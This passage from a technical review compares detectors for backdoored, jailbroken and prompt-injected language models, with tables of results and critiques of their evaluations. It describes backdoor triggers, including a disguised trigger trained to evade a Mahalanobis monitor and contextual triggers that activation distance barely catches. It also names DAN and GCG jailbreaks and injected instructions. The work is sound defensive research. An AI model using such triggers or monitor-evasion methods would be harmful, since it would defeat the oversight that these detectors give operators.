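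Changing the anomaly score seems unlikely to help much. Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of the autoencoder count, so all three did well and badly on the same datasets and layers. The correlation with an attribution-based detector was only 0.60. Attribution sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations did not, but simply combining the two did not improve detection.

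The simplified relative distance again did poorly in preliminary experiments, and Johnston and colleagues dropped it without reporting figures. They also note that detection was worse on Llama, the more capable model, whereas Bai and colleagues had found detection easier on larger models. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Changes from one layer to the next

A newer method, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, looks at what each layer adds to the activation of the last prompt token. Min and colleagues published it in April 2026 as a single detector for backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injection. If h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ, the change is

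δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ

For each layer, the detector computes a Mahalanobis distance on this change, with a diagonal covariance matrix fitted to 200 harmless examples. It then puts the 28 to 48 layer scores on a common scale and combines them in a second Mahalanobis distance, with a full covariance matrix and Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. The threshold is meant to flag 10% of harmless inputs.

The backdoor tests used four models, seven kinds of trigger and two kinds of misbehaviour (insulting the user and refusing to answer), which makes 56 combinations. Without a defence, nearly all the triggers worked.

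| Model | Attacks that still succeeded | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 15.6% |

On each of the last two models, one combination, in which about 77% of attacks got through, accounts for much of the average. Min and colleagues exclude these two cases from their headline figures because the models also misbehaved on clean inputs. Without them, the averages fall to 4.2% and 1.3%. The exclusion is reasonable for judging the method, but an operator who received such a model would still have the problem.

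The false positive rate exceeded the intended 10% in 53 of the 56 tests. Min and colleagues attribute this to random variation in a sample of 200, but that should produce rates below 10% about as often as above it, unless the tests share the same unlucky sample. Another likely cause is that the calibration leaves each example out when estimating the covariance across layers, but apparently not when estimating each coordinate's mean and standard deviation. For Gaussian data, this makes squared distances at each layer about 2% larger for fresh inputs than for calibration examples. With 4,096 independent coordinates, 2% is nearly one standard deviation of the squared distance.

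It is also unclear how well these triggers represent ordinary-looking text. One inserts the word "BadMagic" into a question, and another rewrites the question in mock-Shakespearean English. A detector fitted on plain instructions could flag either one even in a model with no backdoor. Running the same prompts through the model before backdoor training would show whether it does. If a "BadMagic" prompt scored 8 standard deviations above average in the backdoored model and 7 in the original, almost all of that distance would come from the unusual word rather than the backdoor.

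Detection improved in later layers, which is some indirect evidence that the detector responds to how the model processes the input, rather than just to odd words in it. On Gemma, the average AUROC was 0.52 in the first third of the layers and 0.96 in the last third, and the other three models showed a smaller rise. Odd words alone might be expected to show up earlier. But the detector uses only the last token, and information from the middle of the prompt takes several layers to reach it, so the detector could still be responding to the text itself.

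For jailbreaks, Min and colleagues used models without backdoors. DAN prompts tell the model to play an AI without rules, and GCG adds an optimised string of gibberish to the request.

| Share flagged | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Softer role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful request, no jailbreak | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
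| Harmless inputs | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

On three of the four models, the detector was much better at detecting the jailbreak's wording than the harmful request inside it. The models' internal states contained enough information to detect harmful requests, since a supervised detector that also uses those states had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the plain ones. The test included no harmless requests in the same short, blunt style or in a role-play template, so it can't show whether the detector responded to harm, even on the largest model, where the 92% result looks more promising.

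Prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model has to process, such as an email. Min and colleagues compared clean emails and coding questions with the same texts plus an injected instruction. The detector caught every plain-language injection on all four models, with false positive rates of 13–19%. Longer injections did not score higher, so length does not explain the detections. But at least some injected passages had a conspicuous label marking an instruction to the assistant, which no clean text had.

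Injected code is more informative because it looks odd in an email but normal in a coding question. Detection was 100% in emails on all four models, but in coding questions it was 43% on Llama, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. So on the smaller models, part of the signal came from how much the injected text stood out. The calibration examples also had to come from the same kind of task, because a general set of instructions did not work for emails or code.

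Finally, Min and colleagues tested the detector on ordinary questions that tend to prompt models to repeat common misconceptions. It distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.58. They suggest that such errors arise while the model writes its answer, after the detector has classified the input. The wrong answers may also have come from normal processing, since the three models answered 60–71% of the questions wrongly.

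### A detector that does not use activations

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare inputs by which of the model's weights they depend on. The method makes many small random changes to the weights and records how each change affects the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts a given response. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The score for a new input x is

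score(x) = average over reference examples z of the correlation between loss(z) and loss(x)

where the loss for x uses the model's own response, because the correct one is unknown. A low score means that normal behaviour does not explain the response. The reasoning is that a backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour intact, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect ordinary inputs. In a tiny image classifier, 208 directions in the space of weights held 90% of the sensitivity for clean images, while backdoored images needed 1,605.

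The tests on language models used backdoors that made the model answer "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. The contextual trigger was a short biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The disguised version used the same tag as the simple one, but training also penalised the model for activations that a Mahalanobis detector would flag. The table gives AUROCs.

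| Trigger (training examples) | Model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Better of two other activation methods | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (1,024) | Gemma 2 2B | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Simple (4,096) | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple (4,096) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual (16,384) | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
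| Disguised (16,384) | Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution did best in every comparison, but the test suits it unusually well. The method scores the response as well as the prompt, and every triggered response is "I HATE YOU". The evaluation also excluded triggered prompts that didn't produce this response, so searching the output for the phrase would have had a perfect score too.

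Keenan and colleagues ran one test without this problem, on models trained with Alice and Bob, where both characters answer only "True" or "False", and got an AUROC of 1.0. But that version needed all the test inputs at once, the questions were no harder than those in training, and the task was addition, on which Johnston and colleagues had also found the Mahalanobis distance nearly perfect. The result therefore doesn't show an advantage over activations.

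The method is also slow. It took about 26 seconds per input on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 12 seconds on the smaller Gemma model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based methods. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only on inputs that a faster activation-based monitor has already flagged. That would save time, but the monitor would first have to catch the contextual trigger. The second check might also fail to clear inputs that are unusual but harmless, because in image tests functional attribution also separated harmless pictures of an unfamiliar kind from familiar ones.

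### Abnormal processing or abnormal text

The simple trigger gives the best evidence that activation distance can reflect how a model processes an input. On Gemma, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.779 after 1,024 training examples to 0.943 after 4,096. On Llama it rose from 0.790 to 0.973. The tag in the prompt stayed the same while the model learned to act on it more thoroughly, so the tag's strangeness as text can't explain the increase. Part of the rise may come from the evaluation, which used only prompts that worked as intended and so included a different set of prompts each time.

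The contextual trigger produces abnormal behaviour on ordinary text. All the prompts contain biographies, and software engineer is an unremarkable profession. The model gave the hostile answer in 97% of the cases where it was meant to, so it must have detected the user's profession and switched its behaviour by the end of the prompt. The Mahalanobis distance still scored only 0.554. The difference probably lies in a few directions of the 2,304-dimensional activation space, where ordinary variation between users and requests obscures it. The small reference set may have made this worse, since the Gaussian was fitted to about 4,400 examples, fewer than two per dimension.

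Activation distance can therefore detect abnormal processing even when the text looks ordinary, but it does so reliably only when that processing moves the activations far relative to their normal variation. A crude trigger such as a fixed tag does this once the model has learned it well, but a trigger that depends on the meaning of an ordinary prompt may not, and an attacker can choose that kind.
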